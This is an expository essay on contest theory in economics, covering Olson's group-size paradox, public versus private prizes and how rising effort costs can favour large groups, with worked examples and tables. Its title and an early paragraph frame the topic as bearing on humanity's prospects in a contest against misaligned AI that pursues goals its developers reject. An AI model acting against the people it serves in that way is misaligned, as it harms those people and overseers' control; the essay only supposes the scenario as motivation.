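# Public and private prizes in contests between groups, and whether survival against misaligned AI is a public prize

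## How a contest between groups works, and what makes a prize public or private

In a group contest, groups spend effort to win a prize, and each group's chance of winning rises with its share of the total effort. Wars, elections, team sports and lobbying over laws are examples. Much of the research concerns group size. A large group has more people who can work, pay or fight, but also more who can leave the work to others. If the winners must divide the prize, a large group also has to divide it among more people.

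The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups are less successful in furthering their interests, a claim that economists call the group-size paradox. His critics reply that the effect of group size depends on the kind of prize and on how fast the cost of effort rises. The dispute is relevant to how humanity would fare against misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A human coalition would be a very large group, so its prospects depend partly on whether survival is a prize that members divide, one that each member enjoys in full, or one that people who never joined also enjoy.

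### The set-up

A compact version of the model comes from two economists, Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*. Several outcomes are possible and only one can come about: a town will get a hospital, a library or a museum. Everyone who ranks the same outcome first belongs to the same group, and the members of a group are alike. Each member chooses an amount of effort, a, which may be dollars or hours. The efforts of group i's members add up to Aᵢ, and the efforts of all the groups add up to A. Group i then wins with probability

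pᵢ = Aᵢ / A.

A group's chance of winning the contest equals its share of the total effort. If the groups supply 100 units in total and one of them supplies 60, that group has a 60% chance. No group gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses.

*Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta 2015), a review of laboratory experiments, gives a more general formula that raises each group's effort to a power r before comparing them. Setting r = 1 gives the raffle. With r = 2, a group that spends 60 against the other's 40 wins about 69% of the time. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an auction in which the group with the higher effort always wins and the losing group doesn't get back what it spent. In some contests, a group's result depends only on its best or worst performer, rather than on the sum of its members' efforts.

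A member's expected payoff is pᵢw − v(a), where w is what one member receives if the group wins and v(a) is the cost of that member's own effort. Each member takes everyone else's effort as given, including that of fellow members, and adds effort up to the point where one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

(1/A)(1 − pᵢ)w = v′(a).

The left side is the rise in the group's chance of winning from one more unit of effort, multiplied by the prize per member. The right side is the marginal cost, which is the cost of that extra unit. The contest is in equilibrium when every member of every group has chosen their effort this way, so that nobody could do better by changing only their own effort. The models' predictions about group size are comparisons between equilibria.

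### Free riding

Free riding means contributing less because the other members' effort will secure the benefit anyway. Suppose each member of a group of ten would gain 100 from a win and loses 1 for each unit of effort they contribute. The rival group has contributed 50 units. Nine members of the first group have also contributed 50 in total, and the tenth is deciding how much to add.

If she contributes nothing, she still has a 50% chance of receiving 100, which is worth 50 to her. Contributing one unit would raise the group's chance from 50% to 51/101, or about 50.5%. That increase is worth 0.495 to her, less than the unit she would give up, so she contributes nothing. But it would also be worth 0.495 to each of the other nine members, bringing the group's total gain to 4.95, nearly five times what she would give up.

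If the other nine had spent nothing, her first unit would raise the group's chance from zero to 1/51, worth 1.96 to her, and she would keep adding units until she had spent about 21. Whether she does better by holding back therefore depends on what the others have spent. This is why a free rider problem need not be a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which holding back is the better choice whatever anyone else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* makes the same point with the example of a person who may avoid paying for a police force that millions support, yet join a local vigilante group if there are no police.

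The idea is much older than the models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume's observation that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. With a thousand owners, Hume argued, each looks for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

Members can free ride in this way only if they choose their own effort, and in some models they don't. In Mayoral and Ray (2022), *Groups in conflict*, a leader on each side sets every member's effort to maximise the payoff per head, so the tenth member in the example would have to do her share.

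### Dividing the prize

The example works the same way whether the 100 is the tenth member's share of 1,000 in cash or a benefit that she and the other nine each enjoy in full. The two kinds of prize are interchangeable while the group's size is fixed, but not when it grows.

A private prize is one that the winning group's members divide, so that each gets less as the group grows. A public prize is one that each member of the winning group enjoys in full, whatever the group's size. Most real prizes mix the two. A movement for regional autonomy, in Esteban and Ray's example, may want both the region's natural resources and the feeling of independence. They write the prize per member as

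w = λP + (1 − λ)M/N.

P is the value of the undivided part to each member, M is the total value of the part that members split equally, and N is the number of members. The weight λ is the publicness of the prize, from 0 for a purely private prize to 1 for a purely public one.

Suppose P is 100 and M is 1,000. In a group of ten, M/N is also 100, so each member receives 100 whatever the value of λ. In a group of a thousand, M/N is 1. If λ is one half, each member of the large group gets 50 from the undivided part and 0.5 from the divided part, for a total of 50.5.

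The undivided part therefore makes up a larger share of what each member receives when the group is large. This share is the perceived publicness, θ = λP/w. The table gives both quantities for four prizes.

| Publicness λ | Prize per member, N = 10 | Prize per member, N = 1,000 | θ, N = 10 | θ, N = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10.9 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50.5 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
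| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, λ is only 0.1, so nine-tenths of the prize is cash that the winners must divide. Yet for a member of the group of a thousand, the part that nobody has to divide makes up over nine-tenths of what she stands to gain. She also stands to gain far less than a member of the group of ten. A high θ can result from a small private share as easily as from a valuable public one.

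A prize can be public or private whether or not it consists of money. A 10% tariff on imports is worth money to the domestic producers it protects, but Esteban and Ray class it as public because each producer gets the same protection regardless of how many there are. This holds as long as imports still set the price. If new domestic firms displace imports and start to undercut one another, the benefit per firm falls. Water rights and places in an immigration quota are not money, but they are private because one member's allotment is unavailable to the others.

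An oil field is a clear example of a private prize. Its revenue in any year is fixed, so a group a hundred times as large gets a hundredth as much per person. Mayoral and Ray use oil as their main example of a private prize in civil conflicts, and political and civil rights as their example of a public one. When a group wins the right to vote or to practise its religion openly, having more members does not reduce what each member gets.

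Government jobs that a state sets aside for a favoured ethnic group are harder to classify. Mayoral and Ray count them as mainly a public prize because, they argue, the group's size dilutes the gain relatively little. That seems right if the number of jobs grows with the group, but a fixed number of jobs looks more like a private prize such as oil.

### Public for whom?

In ordinary economics, a public good has two properties. One person's use leaves no less for others, and nobody can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as the standard example, and calls goods with the first property but not the second "club goods", such as a film in a cinema. A public prize in a contest needs only the first property, and only among the winners. Outsiders may get nothing or even suffer from it, as a religious minority would if its rivals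 won the power to establish a state religion.

Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, use the example of regions that compete to host an airport. The airport affects everyone in the region that gets it and nobody in the others. They also account for something most of the literature leaves out, which is that some residents of the winning region gain jobs while others get noise. The airport is therefore a public good for some residents and a public bad for others, who may work against their own side.

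A universal public good is a benefit that everyone receives, whichever group secures it. Climate change mitigation comes close. A political right can be universal or limited to one group, depending on who receives it. A free press that serves the whole country is universal, while a vote for only one ethnic group is a public prize for that group. Technology can also change who receives a good. Radio broadcasts once reached anyone with a receiver, but broadcasters can now shut out people who have not paid.

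The gap between winning and losing drives effort in a contest. The textbook chapter *Conflict and Development* defines the net payoff from victory as W − L, the value to the group if it wins minus the value if it loses. If clean air is worth 30 to everyone regardless of who wins, and the winners get a further 100, then W is 130, L is 30 and the stake is 100. The value of clean air cancels out, so it gives nobody a reason to prefer their own group's victory to a rival's.

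Preferring one rival's victory to another's can give a group's members a reason to leave the effort to that rival. Esteban and Ray describe three groups, the first of which much prefers the second group's favoured outcome to the third's. If the second group is putting in a lot of effort, members of the first can put in less, because a victory for the second would suit them tolerably well. Free riding then happens between groups as well as inside them. Esteban and Ray rule this out by assuming that every member is indifferent among all outcomes except their favourite, so that they can study free riding inside the group on its own.

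### How fast the cost of effort rises

Suppose a member of a lobby borrows the money for her contribution from a bank that lends any amount at the same rate. The thousandth dollar costs her as much as the first. If she instead contributes hours from a single day, the first hour may come from time she would have spent watching television, but the tenth comes from paid work or sleep.

The cost elasticity, α, measures this difference. It is the percentage rise in the marginal cost of effort when effort rises by one per cent, or in symbols α = a·v″(a)/v′(a). For borrowing at a fixed rate it is 0, and the cost of effort is linear. If cost grows with the square of effort, α is 1: someone who goes from ten hours to eleven, a rise of 10%, finds the marginal hour 10% more costly. More generally, a cost function of the form a¹⁺ᵅ has a constant elasticity of α. (The letter varies between papers. Mayoral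 and Ray use α for the exponent itself, so that quadratic costs are 2 in their notation.)

Money does not always fit the first case. Esteban and Ray note that lenders are rarely willing to finance lobbying without limit, and once a contributor must use her own money, each further dollar means giving up something she values more. So α depends on credit markets and other institutions as well as personal taste.

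### Three meanings of success

"Do larger groups do better?" can mean at least three things, and writers on the subject have not always kept them apart.

The claim that larger groups have an advantage can mean that they win more often, which is a claim about pᵢ, a group's probability of winning. Esteban and Ray note that this could refer to a comparison between a large and a small group in the same contest, or between one group before and after it grows, with its rivals free to adjust. The claim can also mean that members of larger groups end up better off, which concerns the payoff per member, pᵢw − v(a). Or it can mean that larger groups are more likely to start or join a fight. To study this, Mayoral and Ray compare what a group's members can expect from conflict with what they would get in peace.

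The group more likely to win a contest can still be the one that would rather share the prize. In a made-up example, a group of ten and a group of a thousand contest a purely private prize of 1,000, which the winners split equally, and each unit of effort lowers a person's payoff by 1. If each of the ten puts in 10 units and each of the thousand puts in 0.3, the groups' totals are 100 and 300, and the large group wins with probability 75%. A member of the large group then expects 0.75 × 1 − 0.3 = 0.45, while a member of the small group expects 0.25 × 100 − 10 = 15. Splitting the prize peacefully among all 1,010 people would give everyone about 0.99, which is better than fighting for the large group's members but worse for the small group's. These efforts are not an equilibrium of the model, and the example does not predict how real groups behave.

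Willingness to fight also doesn't show who the aggressor was. Mayoral and Ray deliberately leave that open, since a group that takes up arms over the oil beneath its homeland may see itself as resisting a seizure by the state. Their data record which groups were in conflict and for how many years, which is evidence of readiness to fight but little evidence of who tends to win.

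## Two early answers: large groups lose, or lose only when the prize is divided

### Olson's and Pareto's argument

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wanted to explain why governments so readily adopt protective tariffs. He imagined a measure that costs a thousand people one franc each and gives a thousand francs to one man. Pareto argued that the man will push hard for the measure while the thousand will resist weakly, so he will probably succeed.

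Olson made this a general claim in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965): "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Esteban and Ray, who quote both men, give two reasons why members of a large group hold back. One member's failure to contribute makes less difference when there are many others, and if the prize is even partly private, each member's share is smaller.

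Olson expected only some groups to fail. *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, a 1988 paper by the sociologists Oliver and Marwell, sets out the three kinds of group he distinguished. In a small or "privileged" group, some member wants the benefit enough to provide at least part of it alone. In a moderate group, nobody can provide much of it alone, but some members can make a noticeable difference. In a large group, nobody can make a noticeable difference, so no rational member contributes.

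If "large" just means that nobody's contribution is noticeable, the conclusion is true by definition. Olson saw this problem and restated his claim as an empirical one, that the total cost of what a large group wants usually exceeds any one member's small share of the benefit. That is often true. For example, no motorist would pay for a whole motorway just to drive on it.

### The odds when the winners divide the prize

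The model from the previous section gives Olson's claim an exact form. Take two groups whose members pay 1 for each unit of effort, however much they contribute, so that costs are linear. Each member adds effort until another unit brings in what it costs, which means that

(1 − pᵢ)wᵢ = A

for both groups, where wᵢ is the prize per member in group i and A is the total effort of the two groups. One group's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning, so p₂w₁ = p₁w₂, or

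p₁/p₂ = w₁/w₂.

The odds that one group beats the other equal the ratio of what a member of each stands to gain. If the prize M is private and the N members of the winning group split it equally, each gets M/N, and the odds become N₂/N₁, the inverse of the ratio of the groups' sizes. A group twice as large as its rival therefore has half the rival's chance of winning.

In the contest between ten people and a thousand over 1,000 in cash, each member of the small group stands to gain 100 and each member of the large group stands to gain 1, so the odds are 100 to 1 that the small group wins. The small group spends only 0.98 in total, and the large group about 0.01.

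Pareto's example works the same way, with odds of 1,000 to 1 in the man's favour. He spends only about one franc, without the great energy Pareto expected of him, because the thousand people on the other side spend about a tenth of a centime in total.

With more than two groups, a large one may drop out. Two groups of ten competing for a prize of 1,000 will spend 50 between them. If a group of a thousand could also compete, the first unit of effort by one of its members would give her roughly a 2% chance of receiving 1, her share of the prize. That chance is worth 0.02 to her and the effort costs 1, so nobody in the large group contributes.

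Of the two reasons for holding back, only one explains why the large group loses in these results when costs are linear: its members would have to divide the prize. One unit of effort raises a group's chance of winning by (1 − pᵢ)/A, which does not depend on the number of members. Given the same total effort, one unit from a member of a group of ten million changes the odds as much as one unit from a member of a group of ten.

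### A small cost of taking part

Taking part in collective action usually has a fixed cost, because a member has to find out about the campaign, travel to the meeting or work out whom to write to, however little they then do. *The Group Size Paradox Revisited* (Pecorino and Temimi, 2008) adds a small fixed cost to the case least favourable to Olson. In that case, the cost of effort rises so fast that larger groups provide more of a good even if it is rival, meaning that one member's use leaves less for the others. With the fixed cost, large groups again fail to provide the good if it is sufficiently rival.

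When a prize is purely private, the size of the fixed cost hardly matters, because in a large enough group any fixed cost exceeds a member's share. Suppose taking part costs 0.50 and the prize is 1,000 in cash. In a group of 2,000, each share is 0.50, so a member would break even only if her effort alone turned certain defeat into certain victory. In any larger group, every member would lose by taking part. If the fixed cost were 0.05, the same would be true in any group larger than 20,000.

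An undivided prize has no such limit. If victory is worth 100 to each member and the rivals have spent 50, someone whose fellow members have done nothing gains by contributing, even after paying the fixed cost of 0.50. This is true however large her group is, so the fixed cost may deter most members of a large group but won't deter all of them. That is why Pecorino and Temimi's result requires a sufficiently rival good.

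### When success takes a fixed number of contributors

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, support Olson with a model in which the prize is not divided. Each of n members either pays c or pays nothing. If at least k members pay, every member receives a benefit of 1, including those who didn't pay. If fewer than k pay, nobody receives anything and those who paid don't get their money back. There is no rival group.

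A member's payment matters only if exactly k − 1 of the others pay. If fewer do, her money is wasted, and if more do, she would have had the benefit anyway. The members are all alike and have no way to assign roles, so Nöldeke and Peña study equilibria in which everyone pays with the same probability p. For a member to be willing either to pay or not to pay, her chance of making the difference must equal the cost:

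C(n−1, k−1) pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = c.

C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 contributors from the other n − 1 members. The equation can have two solutions, and it is also always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute. Nöldeke and Peña focus on the equilibrium that is best for the members. They prove that as the group grows, each member becomes less likely to contribute, the group becomes less likely to succeed, and the members' expected payoff falls.

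One of their examples has k = 6 and c = 0.2. In a group of seven, the equation gives each member a 96% chance of contributing and the group a 97% chance of success. In a group of 22, the figures are 25% and 47%. In a group of 23, the equation has no solution. No probability of contributing gives a member a one-in-five chance of making the difference, so nobody contributes and the group certainly fails.

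The collapse depends on the cost. If c is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the chance of success still falls as the group grows, but it levels off at about 79%. These results also assume that k, the number of contributors needed, stays fixed as the group grows. If k grows in proportion to the group, there is always a size beyond which the members can't sustain any chance of success in this way.

The assumption that members can't assign roles matters more. If a group could name six contributors, each would have good reason to contribute, because she would know that the benefit depended on her, and a group of any size could then succeed with certainty. So the model applies best to large groups of strangers with no organiser. It also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits. Nöldeke and Peña cite a study of the case in which one contributor is enough and members know only their own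 costs and benefits. In that case, a larger group may be more or less likely to succeed, and its members are better off.

### The critics' reply

By 1974 other writers, including John Chamberlin and the economist Martin McGuire, were arguing that Olson's conclusion holds only if members have to divide what they win. McGuire did so in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good*. They argued that if each member enjoys the benefit in full, a larger group will provide more of it. Esteban and Ray call this position the "common wisdom" and say that its supporters did not formally prove that the effect of group size reverses.

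Oliver and Marwell made the argument in terms of cost. A good has "jointness of supply" if it costs the same no matter how many people enjoy it. A bridge is the standard example. Lobbying for a tax loophole is another, since it may take the same work whether one company or a thousand benefit.

Oliver and Marwell agree that Olson is right about goods with no jointness. In a simplified version of their example, a university department needs one computer terminal per member, everyone shares the terminals, and each terminal costs $500. In a department of ten, buying one gives the buyer a tenth of full access, so she will buy it only if full access is worth more than $5,000 to her. In a department of a hundred, full access would have to be worth more than $50,000. To make the terminals a collective good, Oliver and Marwell had to invent a rule that they must stand in a public room, because people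 can usually keep such things for themselves. They argue that few collective goods lack jointness. Olson wrote in a footnote that most of the goods in his book "display a large measure of jointness", but according to Oliver and Marwell he never discussed how this affected his argument.

If the cost is fixed, a larger group is more likely to include someone who is willing and able to pay it. Oliver and Marwell give the example of universities deciding whether to join BITNET, an early computer network, when one user's research funds have to cover the whole fee. If one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money, a university with ten users has about a 10% chance of including such a person. A university with a hundred users has about a 63% chance, and one with a thousand is almost certain to include one.

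A larger group may also need fewer contributors. If a software package costs $125 and every user is willing to give $5, it takes 25 people to buy it, whatever the size of the group. If the amounts users are willing to give vary around an average of $5, fewer than 25 of the most generous can buy it. In Oliver and Marwell's calculation, the number needed falls to 20 in a group of 100 and 16 in a group of 10,000, because the larger group has more very generous people.

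Group size makes no difference if the cost is so high that nobody would pay it. Oliver and Marwell would say that the obstacle in the motorway example is the motorway's price, because a motorist wouldn't build it even if she were the only person who wanted to use it.

The weak point is their assumption that each person is willing to contribute a relatively fixed amount, which leaves out much of the free riding Olson described. A researcher who would pay the BITNET fee if nobody else did would still rather that a colleague paid. Nöldeke and Peña mention the version of their game in which one contributor is enough, known as the volunteer's dilemma. In that version, if paying costs a fifth of the benefit and two people can't coordinate, neither pays 4% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises towards 20% as the pool of willing people grows.

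How much this matters depends again on the cost. Oliver and Marwell observe that someone nearly always reports a power cut, however many people it affects. In the volunteer's dilemma, if a phone call costs a thousandth of what the caller gains from restored power, the chance that nobody calls is at most one in a thousand, so the model fits their observation too.

Oliver and Marwell also cite evidence from the 1960s. One study of riots in American cities found that the size of the Black population was the best predictor of disorder, and another found that the size of the student body predicted campus protests. These findings are evidence against the idea that large groups don't act. They are weaker evidence about whether large groups get what they want, because the studies counted disturbances rather than concessions.

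### A public prize with linear costs

Neither the terminals nor BITNET involves a rival group. Katz, Nitzan and Rosenberg (1990), in *Rent-seeking for pure public goods*, analysed contests in which groups of different sizes compete for a public prize. (Economists use "rent-seeking" to mean spending resources to win a benefit that somebody else hands out.) In the basic case, members are alike and a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts.

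With linear costs, if victory is worth the same amount P to each member of both groups, then w₁ = w₂, and by the equation for the odds each group is equally likely to win. A group of a thousand is as likely to beat a group of ten as it is to beat another group of a thousand. Making the prize public therefore removes the large group's disadvantage without giving it an advantage.

The table compares this case with the contest for 1,000 in cash.

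| Prize | Group size | Chance of winning | Group's total effort | Expected payoff per member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 in cash, split equally | 10 | 99% | 0.98 | 98.9 |
| | 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undivided, worth 100 to each | 10 | 50% | 25 | 47.5 |
| | 1,000 | 50% | 25 | 49.98 |

In the contest for the public prize, each group puts in a total of 25 units of effort. If members share the effort equally, that is 2.5 each in the small group and 0.025 each in the large one, but the equation fixes only the group's total, not how members divide it. If a new member joins and contributes one unit, the others cut back by one unit. Extra members therefore don't make the group stronger, but they do reduce the average effort per member, which is why members of the large group end up slightly better off.

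Olson said that a larger group furthers its interests less and that it falls further short of the best level of provision. The second claim holds even here. If the rival spends 25, a group of ten that could decide as one body would spend about 133, because a win is worth 1,000 to its members in total. A group of a thousand would spend about 1,556. Both groups actually spend 25, so the larger one falls much further short of its best level, but it does not lose more often as a result.

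The finding is weaker than it may seem. Nitzan and Ueda, in *Prize Sharing in Collective Contests*, sum up the research on purely public prizes as showing that a larger group's chance of winning is "larger than or equal to" a smaller group's. With linear costs and identical members, the chances are equal, so a large group needs some further advantage before a public prize favours it.

### Only the keenest members contribute

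In most real groups, some members care about winning more than others. Baik, in *Effort Levels in Contests*, first published in 1993, found that if each unit of effort is as burdensome as the last, and equally so for all members, only the member of each group who values the prize most contributes anything. Lee and Song, in *Optimal Group Contest*, call this "extreme free riding".

Another unit of effort raises the group's chance of winning by the same amount whoever supplies it. The member who values the prize most keeps contributing until the next unit is worth exactly 1 to her. That unit is then worth less than 1 to everyone who values the prize less, so they contribute nothing.

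Suppose the member of one group who values victory most values it at 100, her fellow members value it at 90, and the member of the other group who values it most values it at 50. The first spends 22.2 on effort and her opponent spends 11.1, so her group wins with probability two-thirds. Her expected gain after that spending is 44.4. Each of her fellow members can expect 60, despite valuing the prize less, because they spend nothing.

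Adding a million more people who value the prize at 90 would change none of these numbers. In Olson's terms, both groups are privileged at any size, because each has a member who will act alone.

Size can still help indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who values the prize very highly, but the effect may be small. If members' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the highest valuation will average about 91 in a group of ten and about 99.9 in a group of a thousand. That gives the larger group roughly a 52% chance of beating the smaller one. The advantage would be greater if a few people cared far more than the rest, as with Oliver and Marwell's rare users who had both the interest and the funds.

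The result depends on the keenest member being able to keep adding effort without each extra unit becoming more burdensome, and few people can do that. If she runs out of money or hours, others may have to contribute. Epstein and Mealem (2009), in *Group Specific Public Goods, Orchestration of Interest Groups with Free Riding*, study groups whose members value the prize differently and whose lobbying costs are non-linear. They find that the extent of free riding depends on how quickly the return to effort falls.

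### Why a large group may gain an advantage after all

Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1995), in *A general model of rent seeking for public goods*, changed one feature of the contest for a public prize. In their model, group members also care about a private good, and spending on the contest leaves them less to spend on that good. Larger groups then put in more effort. Members still free ride, but they no longer cut back by a full unit for every unit another member contributes.

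Suppose newcomers join a group and the existing members cut their contributions so far that the group's total stays the same. Each existing member now has more money left, so another dollar for herself matters less to her than before, while another dollar for the contest does as much good as it did. She therefore contributes some of that money after all, and the total rises. *Contests with Endogenously Valued Prizes*, an earlier working paper by Riaz, Shogren and Johnson (1992), describes this as an income effect that limits free riding as the group expands.

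The argument assumes that having more of the private good does not make a member value the public good less at the margin, a condition the 1995 paper states explicitly. People who could buy their way out of the problem would violate it. For example, a family that can afford private guards may care less about winning better policing for its district.

The size of the advantage depends on what share of their money people spend on the contest. In a made-up example, a group of a thousand competes with a group of ten for a public prize that everyone values equally. Everyone starts with 10 units of money, and the burden of giving up another unit is inversely proportional to what a person has left. If the prize is valuable enough that members of the small group each give up nearly half of their money, the large group wins with probability 65%. Its members each give up less than a hundredth of theirs,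 so giving up another unit is little burden to them. If the prize is worth one-fortieth as much, members of the small group each give up only about 0.24 units, and the large group's chance of winning falls to 50.6%.

So the income effect gives large groups a real advantage in contests that strain the participants, and almost none in contests that demand little of them. In this example, the effect works entirely by making each further unit of effort more costly than the last, so it is an early case of rising effort costs favouring a large group.

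### When some members would rather lose

In all of these models, everyone in the group wants to win. Baik and Lee drop that assumption in their airport contest, where each resident can work for her region's bid or sabotage it. Costs are linear, and everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain or lose. A region's effective effort is its supporters' total effort minus s times its saboteurs' total effort, where s measures how effective a unit of sabotage is.

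Nobody both helps and sabotages her own region. The outcome depends on how the strongest opponents compare with the strongest supporters. If sabotage is ineffective or the opponents have little to lose, only the strongest supporter in each region acts, as in Baik's earlier result. If sabotage is effective and the opponents have a lot to lose, only the strongest opponent in each region acts, and the two regions compete to avoid getting the airport.

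For example, let s = 1, and suppose the keenest supporter in each region would gain 100 from getting the airport. Without sabotage, each supporter spends 25 and each region has a 50% chance. An opponent who would lose b if her region got the airport therefore has an expected loss of b/2. She could spend 25 to cancel her region's entire effort, and the other region would then certainly get the airport. Cancelling only part of the effort is never her best choice, because each further unit of sabotage reduces her region's chance by more than the one before. She therefore cancels all of it if b is greater than 50 and does nothing if b is less than 50.

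The same reasoning applies in reverse when only opponents are active. If the fiercest opponent in each region would lose 100, supporters stay out as long as none of them would gain more than 50. Between these two cases, for instance when the keenest supporter and the fiercest opponent in each region both have 100 at stake, the contest has no equilibrium in fixed efforts. Whatever effort each person makes, at least one of them would do better by changing theirs.

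The number of residents on each side does not matter in either kind of equilibrium. Even if ten thousand residents would each gain 99 from the airport, a single neighbour who would lose 60 has reason to wipe out the region's effort, provided nobody gains more than 100. A larger group is more likely to include an unusually keen supporter, but also an opponent with that much to lose.

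## Esteban and Ray: rising effort costs can favour large groups even when the prize is divided

Larger groups do worse, as Olson claimed, when the winners split the prize and a member's last unit of effort costs no more than the first. Esteban and Ray argue that effort costs of this kind are unusual. In their 2001 paper, they analyse the case where each further hour or dollar is harder to give up than the one before. If the marginal cost rises fast enough, a larger group wins more often even when the prize is a fixed sum of cash. If it rises more slowly, a larger group can still win more often as long as part of the prize is undivided.

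Esteban and Ray open with everyday observations that seem to conflict with Olson's theory. Pensions, subsidies and health benefits may come out of a fixed budget, so his theory predicts that small groups will be best at claiming them. The very poorest, for example, should form their own lobby and argue that people slightly better off don't deserve support. In practice, Esteban and Ray say, lobbies usually appeal to a characteristic that many people share. This is weak evidence, since a lobby can use broad language to win something for a few, but it is a reason to ask which of Olson's assumptions is wrong.

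### How much each member does

Esteban and Ray start from the basic model's condition for how much a member contributes:

(1/A)(1 − pᵢ)wᵢ = v′(aᵢ).

Esteban and Ray assume that the marginal cost, on the right side, starts at zero and rises with effort. Every group therefore takes part in the contest, because the benefit of the first bit of effort always exceeds its cost.

The members of a group are alike, so each supplies an equal part of the group's effort, aᵢ = Apᵢ/Nᵢ. Putting this into the condition gives one equation for each group:

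(1/A)(1 − pᵢ)wᵢ = v′(Apᵢ/Nᵢ).

These equations have only one solution. For a fixed total effort A, as pᵢ rises from 0 to 1, the left side falls steadily to zero while the right side rises from zero, so the two are equal at exactly one value of pᵢ. That value falls as A rises, because another unit of effort then gains the group less and supplying a given fraction of the total costs each member more. The groups' chances add up to more than 1 when A is very small and to almost nothing when A is very large, so they add up to exactly 1 at a single level of total effort, which is the only equilibrium.

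In the earlier contest between ten people and a thousand over 1,000 in cash, the small group won 99% of the time when every unit of effort cost 1. Suppose instead that a units of effort cost a²/2, so that the marginal cost is a and the cost elasticity α is 1. A member of the small group stands to gain 100 and puts in 1.58 units, while a member of the large group stands to gain 1 and puts in 0.0158 units. Each member of the small group works a hundred times as hard, which exactly offsets the difference in numbers. Each group therefore supplies 15.8 units and has a 50% chance of winning.

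### A race between reward and effort

If a group grows by 1%, its total effort stays the same when each member does about 1% less. Doing 1% less lowers a member's marginal cost of effort by α per cent. Her reward also falls, by 1 − θ per cent, because the group's growth shrinks only her share of the divided part of the prize. Here θ is the perceived publicness, the undivided part as a share of what she receives. If her reward falls by less than α per cent, she has no reason to cut her effort by the full 1%, and the group's total effort rises.

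The larger group therefore has the advantage when 1 − θ is less than α, or

θ > 1 − α.

For a purely private prize, θ is 0 and the reward falls by the full 1%. Whether the group gains from growing then depends on how strongly members respond to the smaller reward. If the odds and the total effort stay the same, a 1% fall in reward makes a member cut her effort by 1/α per cent. With α = 0.5, she cuts it by 2%, which outweighs the extra members. With α = 2, she cuts it by only 0.5%, so the group gains.

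Esteban and Ray derive the condition by asking how pᵢ varies with Nᵢ across the groups in one contest, where A is the same for all of them:

dpᵢ/dNᵢ = (pᵢ/Nᵢ) × [α − (1 − θᵢ)] / [α + pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

The last bracket is always positive, so the sign depends on α − (1 − θᵢ). When a group is already likely to win, pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) is large and further increases in its size make less difference.

Their Proposition 1 compares groups of different sizes within one equilibrium. If α is above 1 at every level of effort, larger groups are more likely to win, whatever the mix of public and private in the prize. More generally, a larger group is more likely to win than a smaller one if the smaller group's θ is at least 1 minus the lowest value of α at any level of effort. Since θ rises with group size, any prize that isn't purely private meets this condition once the groups are large enough, provided α never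 falls to zero.

The Esteban and Ray abstract slightly overstates the result by including quadratic costs among the cases in which larger groups do better "no matter how private the prize". With exactly quadratic costs and a purely private prize, group size makes no difference, as in the example of the ten and the thousand.

Proposition 2 is about a single group that gains members while its rivals stay the same size. This case is harder to settle because the rivals can respond, but the condition is the same. If θ is at least 1 − α, the group's growth would raise its chance of winning at the old level of total effort, and the chances of all the groups would then add up to more than 1. Total effort must rise until they add up to 1 again. That reduces every rival's chance, so the growing group's chance must be higher than before, even though the rivals may work harder in response.

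Members still free ride in this model, but less than they do with linear costs, where a member cuts back by one unit for each unit that her fellow members add. In Esteban and Ray's model the cut is

1 / (1 + αA/2a)

units. For someone who supplies a hundredth of all the effort in the contest, that is 1 unit if α is 0, about 0.17 if α is 0.1 and about 0.02 if α is 1. Once she does less, her own marginal cost is lower, and the cheaper effort draws most of her contribution back. Even a small α therefore removes most of each member's response to what the others do.

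### The odds between two groups

With two groups and a constant α, the condition gives an exact formula for the odds. The marginal cost is then proportional to aᵅ. Dividing the first group's equation by the second's, and using the fact that each group's chance of losing is the other's chance of winning, gives

p₂w₁ / p₁w₂ = (a₁/a₂)ᵅ.

Effort per member is Ap/N, so a₁/a₂ equals (p₁/p₂)(N₂/N₁). Substituting this and collecting the chances on one side gives

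(p₁/p₂)¹⁺ᵅ = (w₁/w₂)(N₁/N₂)ᵅ.

When α is 0, this reduces to the earlier result that the odds equal the ratio of what a member of each group stands to gain. As α rises, group size matters more. For a public prize, w₁ and w₂ are equal, and the odds are the size ratio N₁/N₂ raised to the power α/(1 + α). For a private prize, w₁/w₂ is N₂/N₁, and the odds are N₁/N₂ raised to the power (α − 1)/(1 + α).

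The table shows the larger group's chance of winning when it has a hundred times as many members as its rival.

| Cost elasticity α | Private prize | Public prize |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear costs) | 1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 82% |
| 1 (quadratic costs) | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 82% | 96% |

If members of both groups all worked equally hard, the larger group would win 99% of the time. Both columns approach that figure as α rises, because people vary their effort less when costs are very steep. In every row, the larger group is more likely to win when the prize is public than when it is private. The difference is 49 percentage points when costs are linear, 64 when α is 0.5 and 14 when α is 2.

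Cheikbossian and Fayat (2018), in *Group Size, Collective Action and Complementarities in Efforts*, derive the same odds slightly differently. They write the prize per member as Y/Nᵟ, where the degree of rivalry δ runs from 0 for a public prize to 1 for a private one. When a group's effort is the sum of its members' efforts, the odds are the size ratio raised to the power (α − δ)/(1 + α), so the larger group wins more often if α is greater than δ.

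### Prizes that are partly divided

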